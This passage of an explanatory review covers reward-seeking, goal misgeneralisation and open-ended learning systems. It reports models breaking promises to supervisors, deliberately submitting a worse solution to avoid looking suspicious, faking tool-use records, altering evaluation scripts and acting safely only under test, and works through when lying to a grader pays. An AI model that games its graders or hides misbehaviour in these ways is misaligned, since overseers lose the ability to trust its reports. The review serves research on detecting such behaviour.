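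The reward was correct, as it was for the robot that learned to go to the kitchen. But getting the coin and running right earned the same reward in every training level, so no update could favour getting the coin. If the coin had been somewhere else in a tenth of the levels, and an agent that always ran right had missed it there, that agent would have earned 10% less, and training could have corrected the mistake.

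### Predicting which goal an agent will learn

When several goals earn the same reward, which one an agent learns to pursue depends on its network and what it learned earlier. Brown and Young (2026) studied this in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, using agents in small mazes. Each maze contained a goal object with a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross. Reaching it earned 1 point, and every other step subtracted 0.1.

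They trained 12 agents on one object each and 96 agents on two objects, one after the other. Then they put each agent in mazes that contained two objects and recorded which one it reached first, for all 276 possible pairs. Training had never required a choice between two rewarded objects, so the agents could have behaved erratically. Instead, their choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and modelled the choice as

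P(A rather than B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

For pairs left out of the fitting, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would reach more often 89.7% of the time.

Shape usually influenced the agents more than colour did. The agents kept preferences from the first stage of training after the second, even for features the second goal lacked. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents came to value it more and the new one less, so reversing the order of the stages could change their final preferences considerably.

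To predict such effects, Brown and Young developed a method called latent policy gradients. It describes an agent by a few variables instead of all its network weights, and simulates how training would change them. For an agent with a single goal object, the simulation adjusts the variables to increase

J = P(reaching the goal) + τ × entropy

where the entropy measures how uncertain it is that the agent reaches the goal, and τ allows for agents that pursue their goal imperfectly.

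For example, suppose the variables are a value for each shape and each colour, an object's score is the sum of its two values, and shape values change three times as fast as colour values. Training on a red cross until its score is 4 gives "cross" a value of 3 and "red" a value of 1. In a maze with a blue cross and a red ring, this agent would choose the blue cross 88% of the time.

If the second stage rewards a black cross, the cross already has a score of 3, so the agent reaches it about 95% of the time when the alternative is reaching nothing. The agent has little reward left to gain, so "black" acquires little value. If the second stage instead rewards a black ring, which starts with a score of 0, "black" becomes more valuable.

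Brown and Young report that the method's predictions were accurate, even for types of training sequence it had not seen. This is encouraging for designers who want to anticipate goal misgeneralisation, but the mazes had only a few colours and shapes to track. Nobody has a comparable list of the features that might matter to a large language model.

### Does an agent pursue its reward?

The goal of doing whatever earns reward fits an agent's training in every maze and every game. But Alex Turner argued in *Reward Is Not the Optimization Target* (2022) that a well-trained agent will not necessarily pursue reward itself, because reward can shape a policy without becoming the agent's goal.

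The basic update in reinforcement learning makes the distinction clearer:

change in weights = η × A × ∇ log π(action)

Here η is the learning rate, A is the advantage, and the last term is the change in the weights that would make the action more likely. The reward affects A, so it determines how strongly training reinforces or discourages the action. The formula doesn't require the policy to represent reward. *Physics of RL*, a mathematical essay on how reward-seeking might emerge, gives the extreme case of a model that memorises a table of good actions for every training environment. Such a model could earn the highest possible reward without representing reward.

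Turner's argument shows that reward-seeking is not inevitable, but it leaves open whether training favours it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* suggests that it might, because a single goal that applies in every context can be reinforced in more circumstances than a habit that helps with one task. If a language model trains on a thousand kinds of problem, a trick for sorting lists improves its reward on a few, while working out what the grader checks could improve it on nearly all.

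Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, does not treat this as certain and points out that other goals fit training equally well. A collection of narrower motives could produce the same behaviour, as could a long-term goal that the model pursues by earning reward until it has more influence. But the long-term goal requires an extra step of reasoning that training might never exercise, so the simpler goal of earning reward could replace it.

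A model might also pursue goals closely related to reward-seeking, such as the total reward for an episode, the return that follows its current action, or its own deployment. The first two lead to identical behaviour when the only reward comes at the end, as is usual for language models. A model that pursues deployment might give up reward if a lower score made developers more likely to deploy it.

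### A test that changes what the model believes

A model that seeks reward and a model that does what its developers want both earn high reward when the grader marks correctly, so high reward alone can't distinguish them. Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, report a test that can in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. The grader can be a verifier or reward model in training, an evaluation program, or a monitor once the model is in use.

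A model's written reasoning sometimes provides direct evidence. In one test, a user asked for an odd number, but a stray block of data described a grader that rewarded even ones. A version of OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and returned 4. However, a model can act on a belief without writing it down, and its written reasoning often doesn't match its final action. The researchers therefore changed the belief and measured how the behaviour changed:

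1. Describe a fictional world in which the grader rewards one style of code and another authority, such as users, prefers the opposite style. Describe a second world with these preferences reversed.
2. Use a language model to turn each description into thousands of realistic documents, such as news articles, internal memos and academic papers.
3. Fine-tune one copy of the tested model on the documents from each world.
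4. Give both copies the same coding tasks and compare how often they use each style.

The styles were deliberately trivial. One choice was whether to build a Python list with a compact expression called a list comprehension or with a longer for-loop. The others were between single and double quotation marks and between two ways of handling errors. About 4,600 documents, or 10 million tokens, described each authority's preference, and each copy of the model received the documents for two authorities. The documents described what the authorities wanted but never how AI models responded, so that the tested model could not simply imitate those responses.

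Stating the preferences in the prompt would have taken far fewer resources, but a capable model might treat them as false or identify the prompt as a test. When the researchers tried a similar contrast in a prompt, GPT-5.5 identified it as a test and wrote code in the users' preferred style.

The second authority is necessary because a model may infer one party's wishes from another's. If it learns that the grader rewards list comprehensions, it might reasonably conclude that users like them too. In an early experiment, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required list comprehensions, concluded that the leadership must support the law, and started using them. Giving the two authorities opposite preferences prevents this kind of inference.

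The measure is the difference between the two copies:

gap = R(grader wants f, other wants not-f) − R(grader wants not-f, other wants f)

where R is the share of answers that use style f. If the first copy uses comprehensions in 80% of its answers and the second in 30%, the gap is 50 points in the grader's favour. A general fondness for comprehensions would raise both rates and largely cancel out. A negative gap would mean that the model sided with the other authority.

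Percentage points understate changes near 0% or 100%, where there is little room to move. The paper therefore also uses log-odds:

log-odds gap = ln[R₁ / (1 − R₁)] − ln[R₂ / (1 − R₂)]

where R₁ and R₂ are the two rates in the previous formula. A rise from 50% to 59% and one from 90% to 99% are both nine points, but the first multiplies the odds by about 1.4 and the second by 11.

### Checking that the test works

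Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on models whose preferences they had set. They trained three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b: one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On a set of short Python tasks, every gap favoured the authority the model had learned to please.

They also tested models that Redwood Research had independently trained to hack rewards. For the gpt-oss-120b version, the average gap in favour of the grader on comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. The Kimi K2.5 version changed much less, which matched Redwood's judgement that it had learned to hack less thoroughly.

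This supports interpreting the gap as reward-seeking, although a model can hack rewards without being reward-seeking. For example, it can learn a fixed habit of skipping difficult software tests without representing a grader. A model that does reason about the grader can also earn its reward honestly. Extensive hacking across many tasks is stronger evidence of reward-seeking than a single trick.

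### The rise during o3's training

The main experiment used versions of o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement learning run aimed at improving its abilities. These versions had received no safety training, so the results do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released.

The gap in favour of the grader, averaged over 14 coding evaluations and the three style choices, tended to grow from the early checkpoints to the late ones, though the strength of this trend varied between evaluations. The gaps between two other authorities stayed comparatively flat and near zero.

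The growth therefore seems specific to the grader, but later checkpoints may simply have acted more readily on the documents they had read. That would widen the gap produced by an existing preference for the grader, while gaps near zero would stay near zero. The comparison between the other authorities can't fully distinguish this from a growing preference for the grader.

Højmark and colleagues then replaced coding style with a choice between honesty and completing a task. In the main test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool that it needed for the task. One copy had read that the grader rewards task completion while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had read the reverse. These are the rates at which each copy broke its promise, with the gaps calculated from them:

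| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Gap in points | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint already broke its promise close to 87% of the time before it read any documents, so telling it that the grader rewards completion did not make it much less honest. Telling it that the grader rewards honesty made it far more honest. On the early checkpoint, both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking, probably because they made honesty more prominent. The effect of what the grader rewards also grew on a second test, in which the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports.

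A developer who saw only the 9% might conclude that the model was reliably honest, when its honesty depended on what it believed about the grader. The result comes from one training run. In a first attempt to reproduce it on another model, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RLVR, and did not find the effect. Together, the results suggest that RLVR does not always increase reward-seeking, but they do not identify which difference between the models or their training was responsible.

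### Why this goal is hard to train away

Moving the coin in some training levels could correct the CoinRun agents, but varying the training environments may not correct a model that seeks reward. If that model correctly predicts what each grader will reward, it will earn high reward in every new environment, just like a model that does what the developers intend. New environments separate the two only if the reward-seeking model mispredicts something that affects the grader's verdict.

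Training against bad behaviour can have a similar problem. If a developer penalises a reward-seeking model for breaking promises, the model may learn that this grader rewards honesty, and keep pursuing whatever graders reward in other settings.

Redwood Research expects reward-seeking to be noticeable at first. A developer can test for it by offering the model real control over its own training in an isolated copy and seeing whether it sets its reward to the maximum. The offer has to be honest, and the model has to believe it. But if the developer trains the model to pass this test, the model may only learn to distrust such offers. Training against the clearest signs of reward-seeking could also favour models that pursue influence over their future use, which would be harder to detect.

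### How varied training could favour reward-seeking

*Physics of RL* examines when reward-seeking should grow, using a deliberately simple model of training. It divides a language model's attempts into those that include reasoning about reward and those that do not. The expected reward in one environment is

expected reward = p × S + (1 − p) × L

where p is the probability that an attempt includes reasoning about reward, S is the average reward of those attempts and L is the average reward of the others. The essay calls S the reward-seeking skill and L the local skill, because L comes from habits that work in a particular environment. All three quantities can change during training.

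If training follows the steepest rise in expected reward, and all three quantities are equally easy to learn, the log-odds of p and L change at these rates:

rate for p = p × (1 − p) × (S − L)

rate for L = (1 − p) × L × (1 − L)

Suppose reasoning about reward is rare but useful, with p at 0.001, S at 0.6 and L at 0.3. Then p grows at a rate of about 0.0003, while the local skill L grows at about 0.21, roughly 700 times as fast. L catches up with S before p has had time to grow, so reward-seeking stays rare.

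More environments can reverse this result. Suppose the tendency to reason about reward transfers completely between environments, while each local skill helps only where the model learned it. With 2,000 environments like this one, each adds a small increase to p, and together they raise its rate to 0.6. The local skills still improve at 0.21, so in this example reward-seeking takes over first.

If p started ten times lower, reward-seeking would need about ten times as many environments to take over. *Physics of RL* found the same kind of relationship in its calculations, where the boundary between the two outcomes was roughly a straight line on a graph with logarithmic scales. So reward-seeking can still take over from a low starting probability if training is varied enough.

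The essay also simulated up to 10,000 environments that differed in difficulty and starting skills, with more transfer between similar ones. The pattern remained as long as reasoning about reward gave an advantage on average and transferred at least as well as the direct skills. If reasoning about reward gives no advantage, S equals L, and p does not grow with the number of environments.

The model's weakest assumption is that everything except reward-seeking is mostly local. Arithmetic and the habit of checking one's work also transfer between tasks, so varied training should strengthen them too. That could raise L everywhere and leave reward-seeking with little advantage. The model also assumes that attempts fall neatly into two kinds and that local skills don't help attempts that include reasoning about reward. *Physics of RL* advises against taking its details too seriously and proposes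 experiments on small models to measure the skills and transfers directly.

In December 2026, Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo Research, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research published a more general framework called trait selection decomposition. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) presents it as a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more or less common, and reports tests on several models and training methods.

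*Physics of RL* hypothesises that more varied training favours reward-seeking. The o3 results are consistent with this hypothesis but do not test it, because the checkpoints differed in amount of training and the researchers did not vary the number of environments. A direct test would train copies of one model for the same length of time, some on few environments and others on many, then compare their grader gaps.

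### Does reward hacking lead to wider misbehaviour?

Reward-seeking is one way that learning to hack rewards in a few environments could affect behaviour elsewhere. In 2025, Anthropic reported that models which learned to hack rewards in its coding environments also misbehaved on unrelated tests. Outside researchers could not check this directly because neither the models nor their training details were public.

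*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, repeated the experiment with open models. It used Olmo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and GPT-OSS models with 20 and 120 billion. In one setting, the prompt described the available hacks and told the model not to use them. In the other, the prompt did not mention the hacks, and the models learned about them from about 70,000 synthetic documents before reinforcement learning.

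All four models learned to hack in the prompted setting under most training conditions. In the document setting, both Olmo models learned to hack in each of two runs, but neither GPT-OSS model did. Learning to hack had a much less consistent effect on other behaviour. The table gives the overall misalignment rate and how often the model framed a colleague, which was the test result that usually rose most. The prompted rows are the runs with the most serious examples of misalignment, and the document rows are all the runs in which the model learned to hack.

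| Setting and model | Overall misalignment | Framed a colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt, Olmo 7B, two runs | 4.0%, 4.3% | 18%, 18% |
| Prompt, Olmo 32B | 6.4% | 27% |
| Prompt, GPT-OSS 20B | 4.1% | 4% |
| Documents, Olmo 7B, two runs | 12.8%, 10.0% | 65%, 39% |
| Documents, Olmo 32B, two runs | 6.3%, 5.7% | 25%, 15% |

Most of the overall increase in the document setting came from the colleague test, so the 12.8% does not apply equally to all kinds of situation. That model's increase is also less certain than it looks, because a comparison model trained with the hacks disabled became slightly more misaligned too. When the researchers accidentally combined the documents with the prompt, GPT-OSS 120B learned to hack, but its misalignment rate fell.

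The documents may also have caused some of the misbehaviour. Fine-tuning on them made Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B more misaligned before reinforcement learning began, an effect Anthropic had not found in its own models. Golechha and colleagues tried several changes to make the wider misalignment more consistent, but none worked. Their results support Anthropic's finding that hacking training tasks can lead to broader misalignment, though it does not always do so.

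*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, a study presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, found similarly limited transfer. It trained language models on four games with loopholes, without telling the models to look for them. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes, and some of their strategies for doing so carried over to other tasks.

In some cases, ordinary task performance stayed the same or improved while the exploitation increased, so a developer who monitored only performance would have missed it. Another model could also learn the strategies by training on examples from the first. In several cases, the strategies lasted longer in models that learned them through reinforcement learning than in models that learned them from examples.

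### When deceptive behaviour earns more

Some of the behaviour in these studies misleads people about what a model did or will do. In the ICML study, models learned to claim that wrong answers were correct, and to act safely only in situations that looked like tests. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos in which the model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

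Such behaviour can earn more reward than honesty when the grader pays for apparent success and sometimes fails to notice a false report. Suppose a model has failed at a task. Admitting it earns 0.2 points. A false claim of success earns 1 point if the grader believes it and loses 1 point if the grader detects it. If d is the probability of detection, the expected reward for the false claim is

(1 − d) × 1 + d × (−1) = 1 − 2d

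Lying therefore earns more than honesty whenever d is below 0.4. If the grader detects half of all false claims, a model that claims success after every failure earns 0 on average, and training should favour honesty.

This changes if the model can predict when the grader will detect a false claim. Suppose the grader detects 90% of false claims in half the tasks and 10% in the other half. The average detection rate is still 50%, but a model that lies only in the second half earns an average of 0.2 in the first half and 0.8 in the second, or 0.5 overall. A model that is always honest earns 0.2. A model that represents its grader more accurately can be more selective about when it lies.

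A model can fool a grader without representing it. The robot hand that misled its judges by placing itself between the camera and an object could have learned to do so by trial and error, without representing the judges. Representing the grader makes it possible to adapt the behaviour to new tasks and checks, which a fixed habit cannot do.

Reading a model's reasoning helps only if the reasoning reflects what the model does. Golechha and colleagues found that models sometimes wrote out a genuine attempt to solve a problem and then submitted a hack. This happened more often when a stronger KL penalty kept the model closer to its starting policy. For Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the network's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. Grader awareness is one of the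 conditions that make selective deception possible, though it is not itself deception.

Better detection and a higher reward for honest reports both reduce the advantage of lying. In the example, raising the reward for admitting failure from 0.2 to 0.9 would make honesty the better choice even when the grader detects only 10% of false claims. But the model would then gain little from solving the task, since real success earns only 1.

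## Systems that keep choosing new tasks and goals

In most of the training described so far, designers chose the tasks and the reward in advance. An open-ended system produces new tasks, or new versions of itself, as it runs, and it is never finished. It still needs a rule for deciding which results to keep, because most random changes produce nothing useful.

### Two definitions of open-endedness

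Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, imagine an observer who watches a system's results arrive one at a time and tries to predict later ones. Let L(t, T) be the observer's expected error in predicting result T after seeing the first t results. The system is open-ended for this observer if its results are both novel and learnable:

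novel: for every T > t, some later T′ has L(t, T′) > L(t, T)

learnable: L(t′, T) < L(t, T) whenever t < t′ < T

In other words, there is always something harder to predict further ahead, but each new result makes the later ones easier to predict.

For example, suppose an agent faces an endless row of switches. A quarter of them, scattered at random, each add a point a day while they are on, and the others each subtract a point a day while on. Each day the agent tests one new switch, then leaves it on only if it adds points. The result on day T is the list of settings for the first T switches. An observer who has watched for ten days knows ten settings and should guess "off" for the rest, which is wrong a quarter of the time. On average, the observer will make 5 errors in predicting the list for day 30 and 10 for day 50, so the lists are novel. After watching for 20 days, the observer will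 make only 2.5 errors on average for day 30, so the lists are also learnable.

A television showing random static does not qualify as open-ended. Once the observer has learned that every picture is random, all future pictures are equally unpredictable, so the expected error stops rising. Switching repeatedly to new, unrelated kinds of static would always show the observer something new, but seeing the earlier kinds would not help predict the next one.

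However, randomness that accumulates also meets the definition. Suppose the agent flips a coin every day and adds the result to a list. An observer who has seen t flips will get (T − t)/2 of the first T wrong on average. This number rises with T and falls with t, so the list passes both tests. Hughes and colleagues let the observer choose which features to predict, so an observer who finds coin flips boring can ignore them. The distinction between interesting and trivial results therefore depends largely on that choice.

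Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that an agent can keep producing novel and learnable behaviour without getting better at anything. Their definition therefore starts from a reward. The bit-equivalent of an expected reward ρ is the least information about the environment that an agent needs to earn it:

B(ρ) = the smallest I(θ; A) for which action A has an expected reward of at least ρ

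Here θ stands for the unknown facts about the environment, and I(θ; A) measures how much information the chosen action A carries about them. An environment is open-ended if some agent can earn rewards whose bit-equivalent, averaged over time, keeps growing in proportion to time.

The row of switches also meets this definition. Turning on an untested switch loses half a point on average, so the agent can't profit without information. It needs at least log₂ 3 bits, or about 1.6, for each point of expected reward. After t days, the agent has found t/4 good switches on average and earns about t/4 points a day, less half a point for the daily test. The bit-equivalent of its reward therefore grows by about 0.4 bits a day without end. The list of coin flips earns nothing and needs no information, so it doesn't meet the definition.

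Most standard bandit problems fail too. With 1,000 slot machines, ten bits are enough to identify any one of them, so the agent eventually has nothing useful left to learn. Zhu and Van Roy also show that ordinary Thompson sampling fails in an environment much like the row of switches. A single draw from the agent's beliefs makes infinitely many untested switches look good, so the agent would try to turn them all on. A modified version of Thompson sampling achieves open-ended learning there.

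The reward in this example never changes, so an agent can keep learning forever under a fixed reward if earning more always requires knowing more. However, this definition requires someone to specify the reward, and so far it covers only bandit problems.

Real systems are usually open-ended only for a time or within a narrow field. Hughes and colleagues count DeepMind's Go programs as open-ended for expert players. In David Silver's account, quoted by Dharna and colleagues, AlphaGo Zero rediscovered the standard human corner openings over 40 days of training, then dropped some of them for its own, which professionals now study. But these programs can't discover anything outside Go. Another DeepMind agent, AdA, learned to solve a huge range of tasks in a simulated 3D world, but its novelty began to level off after about a month of training.

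### POET: new courses for walking robots

*Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)* (2019) describes a system that invents obstacle courses while training simulated two-legged robots to cross them. It starts with one robot on flat ground and repeats four steps:

1. Make random changes to courses that their robots can already cross, such as widening a gap or raising a stump.
2. Keep a new course only if its starting robot scores between 50 and 300 on it, giving priority to unusual courses.
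3. Train each robot on its own course.
4. From time to time, try each robot on the other courses, and replace a course's robot if a visitor scores higher.

The second step removes courses that are too hard or too easy to learn from. The fourth step allows a skill learned on one course to help with progress on another. For example, a robot that has learned a poor way of walking can be replaced by one that learned a better way on a different course.

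The reward is fixed within each course. The robot earns points for moving forward, loses a few for tilting and for motor effort, and loses 100 if it falls. A course counts as solved if the robot reaches the end with at least 230 points.

To test whether the detours were necessary, the researchers trained new robots directly on each of five courses that POET had created and solved. The best of five attempts on each course scored between 13.6 and 39.6. The robots walked up to the first difficult obstacle and stood still, because trying to cross it risked the penalty for falling. The researchers also trained robots on gradually harder courses leading straight to the target, with the same amount of computation, and report that this did not reproduce POET's solutions either.

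The researchers chose the courses after POET had solved them, which gives POET the same advantage in this comparison that Picbreeder had with the skull. The experiment shows that direct training misses solutions that POET finds, but not that POET would solve a course someone else picked. POET is also limited to five kinds of terrain feature, and Hughes and colleagues expect it to stop producing anything new once its robots can cross every possible terrain.

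### OMNI: asking a language model what is interesting

Filtering tasks by difficulty doesn't remove trivial ones. A household robot could spend forever learning to arrange the cutlery in slightly different ways, and each arrangement would be learnable and technically new. *OMNI* (Zhang, Lehman and colleagues, 2023) points out that an agent can exploit any simple formula for novelty by producing endless variations like these. It instead uses a language model to identify interesting tasks, because the model was trained on a great deal of text reflecting what people find interesting or boring.

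OMNI first measures learning progress, the recent change in the agent's success rate on each task, and gives tasks with more progress a higher chance of selection. It then prompts a language model with a list of the tasks the agent already does well, and the model labels each of the other tasks as interesting or boring. OMNI multiplies the selection weight of each boring task by 0.001.

The researchers tested OMNI in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. They mixed 15 interesting tasks from the game with 90 boring ones, such as collecting three pieces of wood instead of one, and 1,023 extremely difficult ones. If the interesting and boring tasks all showed equal learning progress, the agent would spend 14% of its training on the interesting ones without the filter, and more than 99% with a filter that classified every task correctly. In Crafter and two other simulated worlds,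 agents trained with OMNI did better than agents that chose tasks at random or by learning progress alone.

The researchers decided in advance which tasks were boring, so the experiment mainly tests whether the language model agreed with them. Judging a new idea whose value nobody knows yet is much harder. When Earle and colleagues let Gemini choose Picbreeder images, the results were hardly more varied than with random choices. A language model's opinion is also still a measure, so an agent that optimised it strongly enough could find tasks that only sound interesting.

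*OMNI-EPIC* (2024) extends the method to new tasks that a language model writes as code. The archive of tasks soon becomes too long for the model to process at once, so the program finds the existing tasks most similar to each new one and uses the model to assess whether the new one is interestingly different from them.

### Coding agents that rewrite themselves

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine in 2003 as a program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are practically impossible for real AI systems. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system starts with one coding agent, a language model with a few simple tools, and builds an archive of altered versions:

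1. Choose a parent from the archive.
2. Use another language model to study the parent's failures and propose one improvement.
3. Have the parent make this change to a copy of its own code.
4. Test the new agent on programming tasks, and add it to the archive if it can still edit code.

The language model inside the agents never changes, so all improvement comes from the tools and instructions around it. The chance of choosing a parent is proportional to

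weight = 1 / (1 + e^(−10 × (score − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + number of working children)

An agent that solves 50% of the tasks and has four working children has a weight of 0.10, while one that solves 30% and has no children has a weight of 0.12. The weaker agent is therefore slightly more likely to be selected.

After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of the tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, compared with 20% for the original agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The table compares the full system with reduced versions, using a smaller sample of Polyglot tasks.

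| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot sample |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always alters the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Original agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive, always alters the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The version without an archive made almost no progress, but it is a weak baseline because it has to keep building on a change even if that change made the agent worse. The greedy version, which always modifies the best agent, is a fairer test of exploration, and it scored about ten points lower than the full system on SWE-bench. The winning agent's ancestors include two that scored lower than their parents, and the greedy version would not have built on agents like these. Self-modification added about as much as exploration did. However, a full run on SWE-bench cost about $22,000, compared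 with $10,000 for the version without an archive or the one without self-modification, so some of the difference may come from extra computation.

When the researchers switched the language model to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 59.5%, compared with 19% for the original agent. The agent that evolved on Polyglot scored only about one point higher than the original when they changed its model, so how far the improvements transfer varies.

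Zhang and colleagues also report a case of reward hacking. The language model sometimes wrote that it had used a tool when it had not, and they ran the system again to reduce these false claims. They checked for tool use with markers that the agent's code recorded whenever it used a tool. One new agent got a perfect score by removing the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone. Another scored 1.67 out of 2 through legitimate improvements. Agents gamed the measure more often when they could see the code that checked them.

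The Darwin Gödel Machine can't change its own rules for choosing parents or keeping agents. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), two related systems, Hyperagents and Gödel Agent, can also edit the procedure they use to make changes. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges an agent by its whole line of descendants. This addresses a weakness of the original, which used an agent's score on programming tasks as a proxy for its ability to produce better agents later.

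### Fixed evaluators and evolving objectives

A system can search very widely without changing its goal. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, both from Google DeepMind, use a language model to propose changes to programs and an evaluator to run and score them. They keep many promising programs to build on, but the evaluator stays the same. In one of FunSearch's problems, a program has to construct as large a set of points as possible with no three in a line. It is easy to check that rule and count the points, so a program can hardly score well without meeting the goal. The search can therefore try very strange programs with little risk.

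Many research problems have no such evaluator. Zhang, Sipling and Di Ventra (2026), in *Scientific discovery as meta-optimization*, built a system that revises its objectives while it searches. They used it to design solvers for 3-SAT, the problem of assigning true or false to many variables so that every three-part condition in a list holds. The researchers wanted solvers that work on very large problems, but testing at that size takes a lot of computation, and solvers that do well on small problems may not do well on large ones.

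One language-model agent writes new scoring functions, others design solvers, and a supervising agent can raise or lower each function's influence. Every scoring function ranks every solver, and the program combines the rankings using weights proportional to

max(median agreement with the other functions, 0) × 0.9^age

where age counts the rounds since the function first appeared. A function with an agreement of 0.6 from five rounds ago therefore has the same weight as a new one with an agreement of 0.35. A function that generally disagrees with the others has no weight, which protects against an eccentric measure but not against a mistake that most of them share.

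The researchers measured each search by the largest problem size at which its solvers completed more than half of 100 test problems. All comparison runs began with a solver that could handle 453 variables. The evolving objectives reached 1,280 variables with the supervising agent and 905 without it. An earlier, larger search had reached 1,810. A single fixed objective written by an expert reached 2,560 in one run but stopped at 640 in another with the same settings.

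The better of these two fixed runs also produced the fastest solver. At 1,810 variables, it needed about 68,000 steps, compared with 113,000 for the best solver from the evolving objectives. At 2,560 variables, it needed 497,000 steps compared with 655,000, but the difference was within the margin of error. There were too few runs to show that either approach is better on average.

The fixed objective had a particular weakness because it predicted performance on large problems by extrapolating from smaller ones. It ranked one solver second among 414, although nobody had tested that solver on problems with more than 320 variables. The combined ranking placed the solver 172nd. In early experiments with fewer restrictions, Zhang and colleagues also saw agents drift from their goals, alter evaluation scripts and select favourable results. A system that can revise its measures therefore needs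 limits on which parts of the evaluation it can change.

### Does any of these systems lack an objective?

Systems that keep choosing new tasks and goals still select by some rule. POET keeps courses of moderate difficulty and rewards walking, OMNI favours learnable and interesting tasks, and the Darwin Gödel Machine favours agents that solve more programming problems. Novelty search rewards novel behaviour, and even natural evolution favours whatever survives and reproduces. Selecting by any of these rules can produce results that satisfy the rule but that nobody wanted.

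Open-ended systems have no fixed description of the final product. POET's rule doesn't specify a particular obstacle course, and a rule that favours learnable tasks selects different ones as the agent improves. This avoids penalising a useful intermediate step for not resembling the goal, but a designer who reads the rule also learns much less about what the system will eventually produce.

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, separate three levels at which such a system can go wrong:

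- The ideal objective is what the designers hope to get, including safety.
- The explicit incentives are what the search actually selects for.
- The agent incentives are what the resulting agents pursue.

They illustrate this with natural evolution, supposing that its ideal objective is beneficial intelligence. Evolution's explicit incentive is survival and reproduction. Humans have their own incentives, such as hunger, which once helped them survive but can now lead to obesity. In the terms used for fixed rewards, explicit incentives that differ from the ideal objective are a bad proxy, and goal misgeneralisation occurs when the agents' own incentives differ from the explicit ones.

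### Why open-ended search may be harder to control

Both gaps also occur in ordinary reinforcement learning, but Ecoffet and colleagues argue that open-ended search makes the first one wider. A designer can reward a classifier directly for accuracy, but has to guess which conditions would lead open-ended search to produce intelligence. They compare the designer's role to regulating an economy rather than designing a product. Small early differences may also have large effects later, which makes the outcome hard to predict from the rules.

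Evidence from biology is mixed on whether people can control the products of an open-ended process such as evolution. Breeders produced tame foxes in only 30 generations, which suggests that people can reshape what evolution has already produced. But the cane toads people released in Australia to control a pest did great ecological damage and didn't affect the pest.

Ecoffet and colleagues add that the gap between the explicit incentives and the agent's own may sometimes be welcome. Humans value justice, art and love for their own sake, although evolution selected only for reproduction. This is a reason not to assume that every departure from explicit incentives is bad. But people judge human values by human standards, and the argument does not show that agents produced by another process would depart in a direction people like.

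One proposal is to measure control in small, harmless systems first. A researcher could run a search for a while, split it into several copies that continue with different random choices, and measure how far the outcomes diverge. In another test, a search would have to fill certain cells of a MAP-Elites archive without ever producing a high-scoring solution in any forbidden cell. This is harder than removing bad results at the end, because the search must never find them.

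Hughes and colleagues connect safety to their definition of open-endedness. If people can no longer learn from a system's results, they can't supervise it properly, and the system is no longer open-ended for them. Hughes and colleagues therefore favour systems that explain their discoveries and bring unexpected, important ones to people's attention. An understandable system can still be unsafe, since people can also learn how a dangerous discovery works. Hughes and colleagues also call for ways to steer the search, but consider doing so without ending its open-endedness an open problem.

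For the Darwin Gödel Machine, Zhang and colleagues ran every agent in an isolated environment with a strict time limit, restricted changes to the agent's own code, and recorded each agent's ancestry so that people could trace where a change came from. They also suggest giving future systems a part that can evaluate and stop the rest, and that the agent can't modify. Their case of the missing markers supports this proposal, but it also shows that a protected evaluator needs evidence the agent can't edit. The agent had no access to the function that calculated its score, but it could still change the records that function used.

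## When a fixed reward is reasonable

A fixed measure of success has produced some of AI's best results, including proofs of famous conjectures and programs that beat the strongest human Go players.

### The reward hypothesis and "Reward is enough"

Richard Sutton, a founder of modern reinforcement learning, proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that all goals and purposes amount to maximising the expected total of a single number, the reward, that an agent receives over time. If this is true, a suitable reward exists for every task, and a designer who gets the wrong behaviour may not have found the right reward yet.

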